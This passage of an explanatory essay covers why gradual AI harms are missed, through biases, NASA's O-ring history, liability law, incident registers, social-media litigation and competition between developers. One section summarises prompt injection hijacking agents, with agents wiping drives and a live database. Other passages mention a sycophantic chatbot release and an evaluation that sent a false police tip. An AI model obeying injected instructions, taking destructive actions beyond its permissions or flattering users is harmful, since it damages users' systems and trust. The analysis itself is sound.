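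Emotion may explain some of the gap, since people associate a frozen lake with skating. When the researchers relabelled the lake data as "above 29°F" and "below 29°F", people rated the effect lower if the trend was weak, but about the same if the trend was clear.

A benefits office could use this by publishing a list of the months in which its software wrongly cut off somebody's benefits, instead of an error rate that rises slowly from 2.0% to 2.3%. The list would probably alarm more people, but it would not necessarily inform them better, because it would not distinguish a month with one victim from a month with 500 and might suggest a sudden failure that never happened. The experiment shows that presentation affected people's ratings, but it had no correct rating to compare with the 6.6 or the 7.5, so it does not show that the people who saw temperatures underestimated anything.

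### Growth that people misjudge

Some harms grow faster as they accumulate, and people are bad at estimating this kind of growth. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate a product:

8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1

When one group of people estimated 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, their median guess was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, and their median guess was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated from them, so the group that began with small numbers guessed too low by a factor of nearly 80.

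People watching the early years of a compounding harm may make the same mistake. But the mistake is just as likely to make people underrate a sudden takeover, since many takeover scenarios depend on AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. It is therefore not a reason to think that people neglect gradual harm in particular.

### Looking for a villain

People are quick to see intentions, even where there are none. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched triangles and a circle move around a screen and described them as characters who chased, fought and escaped one another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on why people attribute human qualities to nonhuman things.

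One explanation, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that evolution favoured too many false alarms over too few. If missing a predator is 1,000 times as harmful as running from a bush, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above one in 1,000. People who follow this rule will often run when there is no predator. This evolutionary explanation is hard to test, but the tendency it is meant to explain is well established.

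Chatbots strongly trigger people's tendency to attribute human qualities to things that aren't human. Until recently only people could hold a varied conversation, so fluent language was good evidence of a mind. Users credited even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing faces in clouds and point out that people may do it even when they know a chatbot is a computer program. Decades of science fiction about near-human machines reinforce the habit.

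This part of the account rests on evidence about AI itself. It is plausible, but much less certain, that people who look for intentions overlook harms without a culprit. That would explain why a polite chatbot seems safe to someone who judges danger by apparent motives, even if months of flattery are harming that person. It would also explain why American lawmakers have done more about deepfakes, which have an obvious wrongdoer, than about unfair automated decisions, though industry lobbying could explain that difference too.

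Popular stories may leave out the dull harms. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought most stories presented AI either as a threat or as a cure for nearly everything. In the threatening stories, a superintelligence took over or machines endangered somebody's job or safety. The scholars thought stories about AI in everyday life were missing, partly because they were less sensational and so attracted less attention and advertising money.

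These interviews are evidence of what experts believed about the stories, but Chubb and colleagues did not count the stories or measure their effect on audiences. The interviews took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and many people now have their own everyday stories about AI.

### Rejecting the film version

A person who decides that killer robots are silly may dismiss AI risk altogether. Tversky and Kahneman suggested a mechanism that would explain this. When people judge an event that has never happened, they try to imagine how it could happen. If they can't think of a plausible story, they treat the event as nearly impossible. Once they have thought of one vivid story, they find it harder to think of others.

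Suppose someone has seen *The Terminator* and little else about AI risk. When a colleague mentions that AI could be dangerous, this person thinks of the film, reasonably decides that a robot army is absurd, and has no other scenario to consider. If the total chance of AI doing serious damage is 20%, and a robot uprising accounts for 1 percentage point of that, ruling out the uprising should lower the estimate to 19%, but someone who has pictured only the uprising lowers it to nearly zero.

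People who make this mistake would overlook both gradual harm and the serious argument that AI could take over, neither of which requires a hateful machine. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that film clichés make a takeover look like a problem for superheroes instead of policymakers. But a vivid film can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers would have experienced this after watching a film about an accidental nuclear war. The effect of a film about AI presumably depends on how plausible the viewer finds it, but no experiment described here has measured that.

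### Biases that favour everyday harms

Several of these causes can draw attention towards present harms as easily as away from them, and few have much evidence from AI.

| Possible cause | AI harms it would make more noticeable | Where the evidence comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Suicides linked to chatbots | Word and name experiments, plus uncontrolled search data on AI |
| Dread | Extinction and other mass deaths | Ratings of nuclear power and other hazards |
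| Feeling for one victim | The death of a named teenager | Charity experiments with mixed results |
| Shifting baselines | Sudden changes | Posts about the weather |
| Attention to intentions | Rogue agents, scams and deepfakes | Chatbot users do see minds, but the effect on worry is a guess |
| Personal relevance | Job losses and harm to children | Memory research, plus one test of messages about AI |

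For the message test in the last row, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge rapid growth, and engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives, but acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines warning of extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, so people do not simply shut out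 such warnings.

The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public engaged with AI risk, and the result supports the strategy the paper recommends. The test also measured how persuasive people found each message, not how large they thought each danger was. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can change a theme's score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

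Still, the result doesn't fit easily with the idea that people naturally focus on dramatic dangers over mundane ones. Inequality, a typical slow and scattered harm, also did badly, but job losses did well even though they may come gradually. The most likely reason is that people can picture themselves losing a job. They may therefore notice a slow harm if they can see what it would do to them or their children. Few people could have seen that with the health-care software.

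### Disagreement without bias

People can also rank a sudden takeover above gradual harm for reasons other than bias. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what AI would become and what would cause what, and seldom about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects people to develop defences as AI improves, whereas Yampolskiy thinks that nobody will get a second chance after a failure.

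Arguments about AI and human relationships depended more on values and definitions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, pointed to evidence that such apps reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the evidence, but he questioned whether comfort from an artificial partner was the kind of good that mattered. Someone who sides with Kuyda may seem to underestimate a slow harm when they disagree that it is a harm at all.

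Podcast guests are an unusual group, and the reasons they give in public may not be what formed their opinions. But their disagreements show why a ranking of dangers is weak evidence of bias. A fairer test would specify the probabilities and death tolls in advance. Researchers could describe one AI system with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people in a single accident and another that will kill 1,000 people one at a time over ten years, so that each would cause 1,000 expected deaths. If people spent far more to prevent the accident, their forecasts could not explain the difference, though a considered belief that a disaster on that scale is worse than the same number of separate deaths still might.

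## Why do organisations and governments miss them?

Organisations often miss the same slow harms that individuals overlook, even though they can keep records for decades and pay people to look for trouble. They miss them because staff get used to a problem, nobody in particular is responsible for it, the people it hurts don't organise, or it never appears in the figures.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

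*Normalisation of deviance* occurs when an organisation comes to treat a known departure from safe practice as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes how they came to accept that it did.

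| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Kept the basic design, which a NASA engineer called "unacceptable" |
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring on the second flight | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 1982–83 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Waived the rule that required a backup |
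| Early 1984 | Two rings eroded on one flight | Accepted that some erosion would happen again |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, soot got past a main ring and heat reached its backup | Kept flying |

For the 1984 decision, Thiokol estimated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage would still seal. Engineers had once expected no damage, but each decision became the starting point for the next, and they now had a figure for how much damage was safe, with a margin of 0.005 inches.

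One of the safety checks probably made things worse. Technicians tested the rings for leaks by pumping air into the joint, and NASA raised the pressure between 1983 and 1984. Engineers came to suspect that the air was blowing holes in the putty protecting the rings, and that these holes channelled hot gas onto them. The Commission's table lists heat marks, erosion or escaping gas on 2 of the first 8 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15.

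Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the trend, obvious in hindsight, was harder to see at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a damaged ring would be followed by a clean flight that seemed to confirm the latest fix. Others were weak, because they came from conditions nobody expected to see again. Eventually the damage became so routine that engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

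The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be more than one in three. Challenger's last flight was the 25th shuttle flight, and its joints were at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who approved the Challenger launch did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or that Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. Vaughan puts less weight on missing information. She argues that people throughout NASA knew about the damage but had come to see it as acceptable, and that senior reviewers relied on the same engineers' assessments. If she is right that staff mostly followed the rules when they approved the flights, stricter enforcement would not have saved Challenger. Many people now use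 her term, "normalization of deviance", more loosely. Schneier, in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, describes a process in which "flagrant violations of procedure become normal".

The Commission's main structural remedy was a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left each space centre with its own safety organisation, paid for by the activities it was supposed to check. Later budget cuts shrank the safety staff again. NASA had also got used to insulating foam hitting shuttles, which had been happening for years. In 2003, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return, killing seven more astronauts.

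The Columbia accident shows that incomplete reforms can fail, though Vaughan points out that we can't see any accidents they prevented. Investigators then asked for an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. But at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 67%, so we can't tell from this record whether the second round of reforms worked.

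### "It worked last time"

Security researcher Johann Rehberger argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that companies selling AI are repeating NASA's mistake. He published the piece on his blog, Embrace The Red, in December 2025.

Language models make things up and sometimes ignore instructions. Attackers can also take control of a model by hiding instructions in a web page or email it reads, which is called prompt injection. Rehberger therefore wants other software to check a model's output before it triggers any action, for example by refusing to delete a file unless the user has permission. He says companies instead let unchecked output trigger serious actions, and drop human oversight after a period without trouble. Vendors sell agents while warning customers that those agents might compromise their computers. Agents have formatted hard drives and wiped a company's live database.

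The programmer Simon Willison shares the worry, and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic damage that makes headlines.

These examples show that agents fail and that companies sell them anyway, but not that standards have slipped, which is what the term means. The Commission could show that standards had slipped at NASA because engineers had written down what they expected, inspected the boosters after each flight and recorded every decision to accept more damage. A company that never set a limit has been careless from the start, so it had no standard to slip from. To show a decline, researchers would need something like the share of an agent's actions that a person approved, month by month, at the same company.

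Anthropic, by contrast, treated a minor failure as a warning, as NASA should have. After the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, even though the tip had done little harm.

Rehberger's remedy, a permission check, works even if the staff have become complacent. Remedies that depend on culture are harder to specify. Schneier lists some from John Banja, who studied the problem in health care, such as paying attention to weak signals and making it safe for staff to speak up, and calls them "good, but general".

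### When nobody can prove who caused the harm

NASA was in charge of the launch, but responsibility for an AI system can be split among several parties. A hospital's diagnostic tool may involve a developer that trained the model, a company that built it into a product, a hospital that bought it and a doctor who used it. If the tool misses a cancer, the developer, the hospital and the doctor may each have a partly valid defence. The developer can say the hospital used the tool on the wrong patients, the hospital can say the doctor should have checked the result, and the doctor can say the hospital told her to use it.

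Even with only one defendant, scattered harm is hard to prove. In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the injury. If all the evidence is statistical, then

chance that the tool caused a given injury = (risk with the tool − risk without it) / risk with the tool

Suppose doctors miss 10% of cancers without a tool and 15% with it. Among 1,000 patients with cancer, they will miss 150 cases instead of 100. The tool caused 50 of those misses, but nobody knows which, so each of the 150 patients has a one in three chance of having been harmed by it. With no other evidence, all 150 would lose in court, because the tool has to more than double the risk before any of them can win. If it raised the share of missed cancers to 21%, all 210 patients could win, including 100 whom it had not harmed.

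The European Union has tried to make such cases easier. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant shows this is likely. Nobody yet knows how well this will work. The directive covers injury and damaged property but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help someone unfairly refused a loan by a biased tool.

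Curtis and colleagues would put more of the responsibility on organisations that deploy AI, since they decide how to use it. They point out that the people most affected are often those who have the least power and know the least about how AI is being used on them. Between 57% and 66% of the people they surveyed said they would be more willing to use AI with safeguards such as regular independent reviews. This shows that reviews would increase trust, but not that they would reduce harm. Curtis and colleagues also warn that published principles can give the impression that an organisation is managing risks when it isn't.

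### Large gains for a few, small losses for many

People may do nothing about a small loss even when they know who caused it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a new rule would save ten million people $20 each and cost four companies $25 million each. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars fighting it, while hardly anyone will give up a weekend for $20. People would get the $20 even if others did the work, so most of them leave it to others.

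Colorado's law on automated decisions fits this pattern. Industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken it, while many of the people it would have protected could not have known they needed it. Olson's argument also helps explain why American lawmakers have done more to protect children from chatbots. The death of a child is an enormous loss to a family, and a few bereaved families can start a campaign.

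The usual remedy is to give someone a reason to act for everyone affected. A law firm can bring a class action for a share of the payout, and a state attorney general or a regulator can sue on the public's behalf. One class action won repayments for hundreds of thousands of Robodebt victims, few of whom could have afforded to sue alone. But lawyers and officials can only sue over harm they know about, so it matters a great deal how institutions count harm.

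### Harms that never become an incident

Two public registers are meant to track AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents worldwide.

Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists. The total is also small compared with the number of AI-related complaints the FBI counted for 2025, which was nearly a hundred times as large, though a single incident in the database can have many victims.

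More complete reporting would still miss some harms. The fall in unaided adenoma detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres may be an example. If AI caused it, about 6 more patients in every 100 went home with growths that a doctor would once have found. Their examinations looked normal, so nobody could identify these patients and the doctors had nothing to report.

An institution can detect this kind of harm only by comparing rates. A hospital could track how often its doctors find adenomas without AI, and a benefits office could track how often appeals succeed. Each would start before introducing a system and continue until well after. We know comparisons can work because Obermeyer and colleagues used them to find bias in the health-care software that a register of incidents would not have revealed.

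### What the EU's AI Act would catch

The European Union's AI Act requires both kinds of counting. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
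- serious harm to property or the environment.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or public benefits, must report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their system caused or probably caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning about it. They must also collect and analyse data on how a system performs for as long as people use it.

Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers have since delayed key provisions. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

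The table gives a rough reading of how the high-risk rules would apply to some of the harms described so far, if they happened in Europe with the rules in force.

| Harm | Incident reports | Monitoring after sale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health-care software that scored sick Black patients too low | Yes, once somebody recognised it as unlawful discrimination | Only if the provider compared scores with patients' health |
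| Robodebt | Probably not, since simple arithmetic is unlikely to count as AI | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Doctors losing skill | No, unless someone traced a missed cancer to it | Unlikely, since the data would be about the software |
| A chatbot that flatters its users | Not normally, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems | Not normally, for the same reason |

The clause on fundamental rights applies even when no one is injured. But the duty to report depends on a likely causal link, which is hard to establish when harm is scattered. Monitoring is more promising because it uses data from ordinary cases, but the provider draws up the monitoring plan. So a company that thought its software should predict cost could check the predictions carefully for years and find nothing wrong.

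### How long it took with social media

Social media gives a rough idea of how long the law takes to deal with a slow harm. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company now called Meta knew Instagram could damage teenagers' mental health (The Korea Times, *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). In October 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against the company (The Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023).

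The first verdicts came in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about safety (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026).

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. The judge approved the deal within hours, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* that Meta must pay about $12 billion regardless, and that the rest depends on whether its rivals accept similar terms. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Facebook and Instagram users under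 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and will no longer see how many likes a post has. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

The national settlement therefore came about five years after the first big newspaper reports and almost 16 years after Instagram's launch in 2010. A girl who was 13 when the reports came out was 17 or 18 when Meta settled. Even if Meta pays the full $17 billion, the payments will average less than 1% of its 2025 revenue per year, so the changes to the apps may matter more than the money.

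The case avoided some of the obstacles that let scattered harms go unchallenged. Attorneys general acted for millions of families who had little reason to sue alone. They accused Meta of deceiving the public and collecting children's data illegally, so they did not have to prove that Instagram had made any particular child ill. Individual claimants do have to prove something similar, and more than 3,300 of their cases are under way in California's state courts alone, according to The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026). Many of these cases may end without a public finding. Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, reports that four companies settled with two teenagers on confidential terms just before or during a trial this autumn.

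The states also had Meta's own research. A former engineering director testified that internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than the company disclosed. Meta had promoted a feature that reminded teenagers to take a break, but an internal document showed that only 1.8% of them used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

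AI companies have an incentive not to study how their chatbots affect people over several years, because the findings could later be used as evidence in lawsuits against them. Independent auditors could reduce this problem if they had access to a company's data and the right to report what they found. Meta's auditor will have both, but has not yet shown whether the new limits make teenagers healthier.

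The settlement did not prove that social media harms teenagers in general. Meta denied the allegations, and research on adolescents' well-being is mixed. The comparison shows how long it took to hold a company responsible, but not how large the harm was.

### The case for waiting

Institutions do correct slow harms once somebody measures them. The maker of the health-care software helped remove most of the software's bias without a lawsuit or a new law, and OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering model. On this view, it is better to wait for good evidence than to regulate every harm researchers can imagine.

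Acting early can also hurt people. Suppose a health ministry had read the Polish study in 2025 and banned AI from colonoscopy to protect doctors' skills. A year later, the Norwegian trial found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. In the pooled trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by eight percentage points. If that gain held, then in every 100,000 examinations under the ban, doctors would have missed every adenoma in about 8,000 more patients. Some of those growths would have become cancer, though many never would.

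Waiting to regulate also has a cost, which is the harm that a rule would have prevented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product does $1 billion of harm a year, and a rule that would prevent all of it costs $300 million a year. The rule would prevent an expected $200 million of harm a year, which is less than it costs, so it is better to wait. If the chance were 40%, the rule would prevent an expected $400 million a year, so it would be better to act.

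Better measurement could be worth more than either choice. If the harm is real, the rule saves $700 million a year after its own costs, so learning this in two years instead of five saves $2.1 billion. At a 20% chance that the harm is real, the expected saving is $420 million, which is 21 times the cost of a $20 million study that settled the question that early. But the company selling the product might have no reason to fund the study.

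## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

A company that stops to study a slow harm may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. This pressure has clearly affected what AI developers are willing to promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published safety policies that make some precautions depend on what competitors do. It is much harder to tell whether competition has made their products more dangerous, because cost, politics and new evidence have also changed how developers behave, and several developers slowed down in 2026.

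### A race that punishes caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple model of an AI race, which the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

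score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability *s* the AI works, and the winner gets a payoff of 1 while each losing team gets 1 − *e*. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets 0. The value of *e* measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

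s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, its safety level is only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If *e* is 0.5, its safety level rises to 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. The leader takes these risks even though it always wins, because the second team would overtake it if it were any safer.

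Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary at random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | How much they mind losing (*e*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

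Knowing each other's progress makes the race more dangerous because two teams sometimes discover that they are almost level, and the leader then can hardly slow down for safety without losing its lead. AI companies are closer to the case where teams know each other's progress, since they publish test scores and can try one another's products.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, the race happens once, precautions always slow a team down, and no customer or court can punish a careless team. These assumptions fit a race to superintelligence better than the market for chatbots.

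### When markets reward safety

Competition over everyday products has no set end point. A developer whose product fails can lose customers, pay damages or face higher insurance premiums, so it has a commercial reason to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) discusses market pressure, liability law and regulation as incentives of this kind.

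In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of a market that has rewarded safety. Before Uber's fatal crash in 2018, its engineers had switched off an emergency brake, partly because they feared looking bad next to competitors. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year. Waymo, which has the strongest published safety record, still carries paying passengers.

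Uber and General Motors were also losing a lot of money on self-driving cars, so safety wasn't the only reason for these outcomes. Competition also seems to have encouraged Uber's mistake, and the market punished the company only after a woman had died. Still, a crash has a time, a place and an identifiable car, so customers and regulators could tell which companies had failed. They can't easily do this when a chatbot makes people slightly lonelier or a medical tool makes doctors slightly less skilled.

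Suppose a month of extra testing would prevent $100 million of harm to users. The delay would cost a developer without rivals $1 million, but a developer with rivals would lose $20 million as customers went elsewhere. If the harm is visible, lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer $50 million. If it is scattered or delayed, they would cost only $2 million.

| Kind of harm | Cost to the developer if it skips the test | Developer without rivals | Developer with rivals |
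| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible | $50 million | Tests | Tests |
| Scattered or delayed | $2 million | Tests | Skips the test |

With these invented numbers, competition makes no difference to visible failures but removes the incentive to look for diffuse harm. Real competition can also make developers safer, because it lets unhappy customers switch to a rival. But people won't leave because of a harm they haven't noticed, and some prefer the product that may harm them, as Ibrahim and colleagues found with sycophantic chatbots.

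### Why developers find it hard to cooperate

Developers might all prefer to be careful together and still end up rushing. Suppose two companies each choose whether to take care, and their choices give the first company these payoffs:

| First company's choice | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take care | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

The first company gains by rushing whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both rush and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if neither had rushed.

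Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the numbers in the table: companies gain more from being careful together (3), lose less from being careful alone (0), gain less from rushing alone (4), or suffer more when everybody rushes (1). If a law fined careless companies enough to cut the 4 to a 2, a company that trusted its rival to be careful would do best by being careful too.

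Companies may also misjudge the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think that some people wrongly see developers' interests as more opposed than they are, or care too much about whether their side gets ahead and too little about whether everyone is better off. Correcting those beliefs would be easier than changing the law, but it wouldn't help much if a company really could gain a lot by rushing.

In the race model, knowing that a rival is close behind may make a leader take more risks, but this account suggests that knowing the rival has thorough safety checks may make the leader more willing to wait. Outside evaluators could help by confirming that the checks exist without publishing how capable an unfinished model is.

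### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. OpenAI updated its own, the *Preparedness Framework*, on 15 April 2025. Under the new version, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause has conditions. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because small increases add up. If the first unsafe release creates a 10% chance of disaster and each later one adds 1 percentage point, four more companies could each call their own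 contribution small while together adding 4 points. The clause is good evidence that competition affects what OpenAI will promise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival.

The same version dropped persuasion from the capabilities that OpenAI tracks most closely. The first version, from 2023, had covered persuasion alongside cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and autonomous behaviour. The new one tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

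OpenAI attributed its decision on persuasion to a stricter test for which capabilities to track, not to competition. One criterion was that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, which excludes most gradual harms by design, however large they become. The decision looks fairly reasonable in hindsight, because Velez and colleagues later found that eight weeks of covert argument had almost no effect. But nobody had run that experiment when OpenAI made the decision.

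The evidence on testing is more worrying. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to stay ahead. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations may be true, and faster testing isn't necessarily worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

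Longer testing before release would not be enough to find harms that build up in users. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o nine days after publishing the framework. It had no test for sycophancy, so six months of the same tests might also have missed the problem.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it lacked them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer includes this promise.

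Anthropic weakened its promise mainly because of what competitors might do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy keeps the safeguards that Anthropic already had, including protections against the misuse of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It moves some stronger measures, such as security that could stop well-resourced governments from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. An appendix sets out what it will do in response to its competitors:

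| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good |
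| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" here means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The first promise closely resembles the solution to the race model, in which a leader can slow down for safety by as much as its lead, but no more. The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor. This is the most dangerous case in the model, and Anthropic has not promised to delay in it.

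That case may be getting closer. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) began also counting a model as highly capable if AI's help appears to have doubled the rate of AI progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. Anthropic's threshold instead compares progress with what would have happened without AI's help, but METR's estimate suggests that the threshold may be close.

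Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain why the change worried critics. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn a lot of public attention and perhaps a response from regulators, but publishing a report that acknowledges a high risk and justifies the release probably won't. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken theirs. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Its policy guarantees an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

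Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy, mainly because they think the roadmap and risk reports make Anthropic more open and help compensate for the lost promise. The loss also troubled them less than it did some critics, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. The old promise had an escape clause in a footnote, which by the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows, but add that if the problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

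Their argument is persuasive as a defence of honesty. But if it is right, Anthropic would probably have carried on under the old promise too, which is little comfort to anyone who wanted to know that at least one developer would stop.

### The slowdown of 2026

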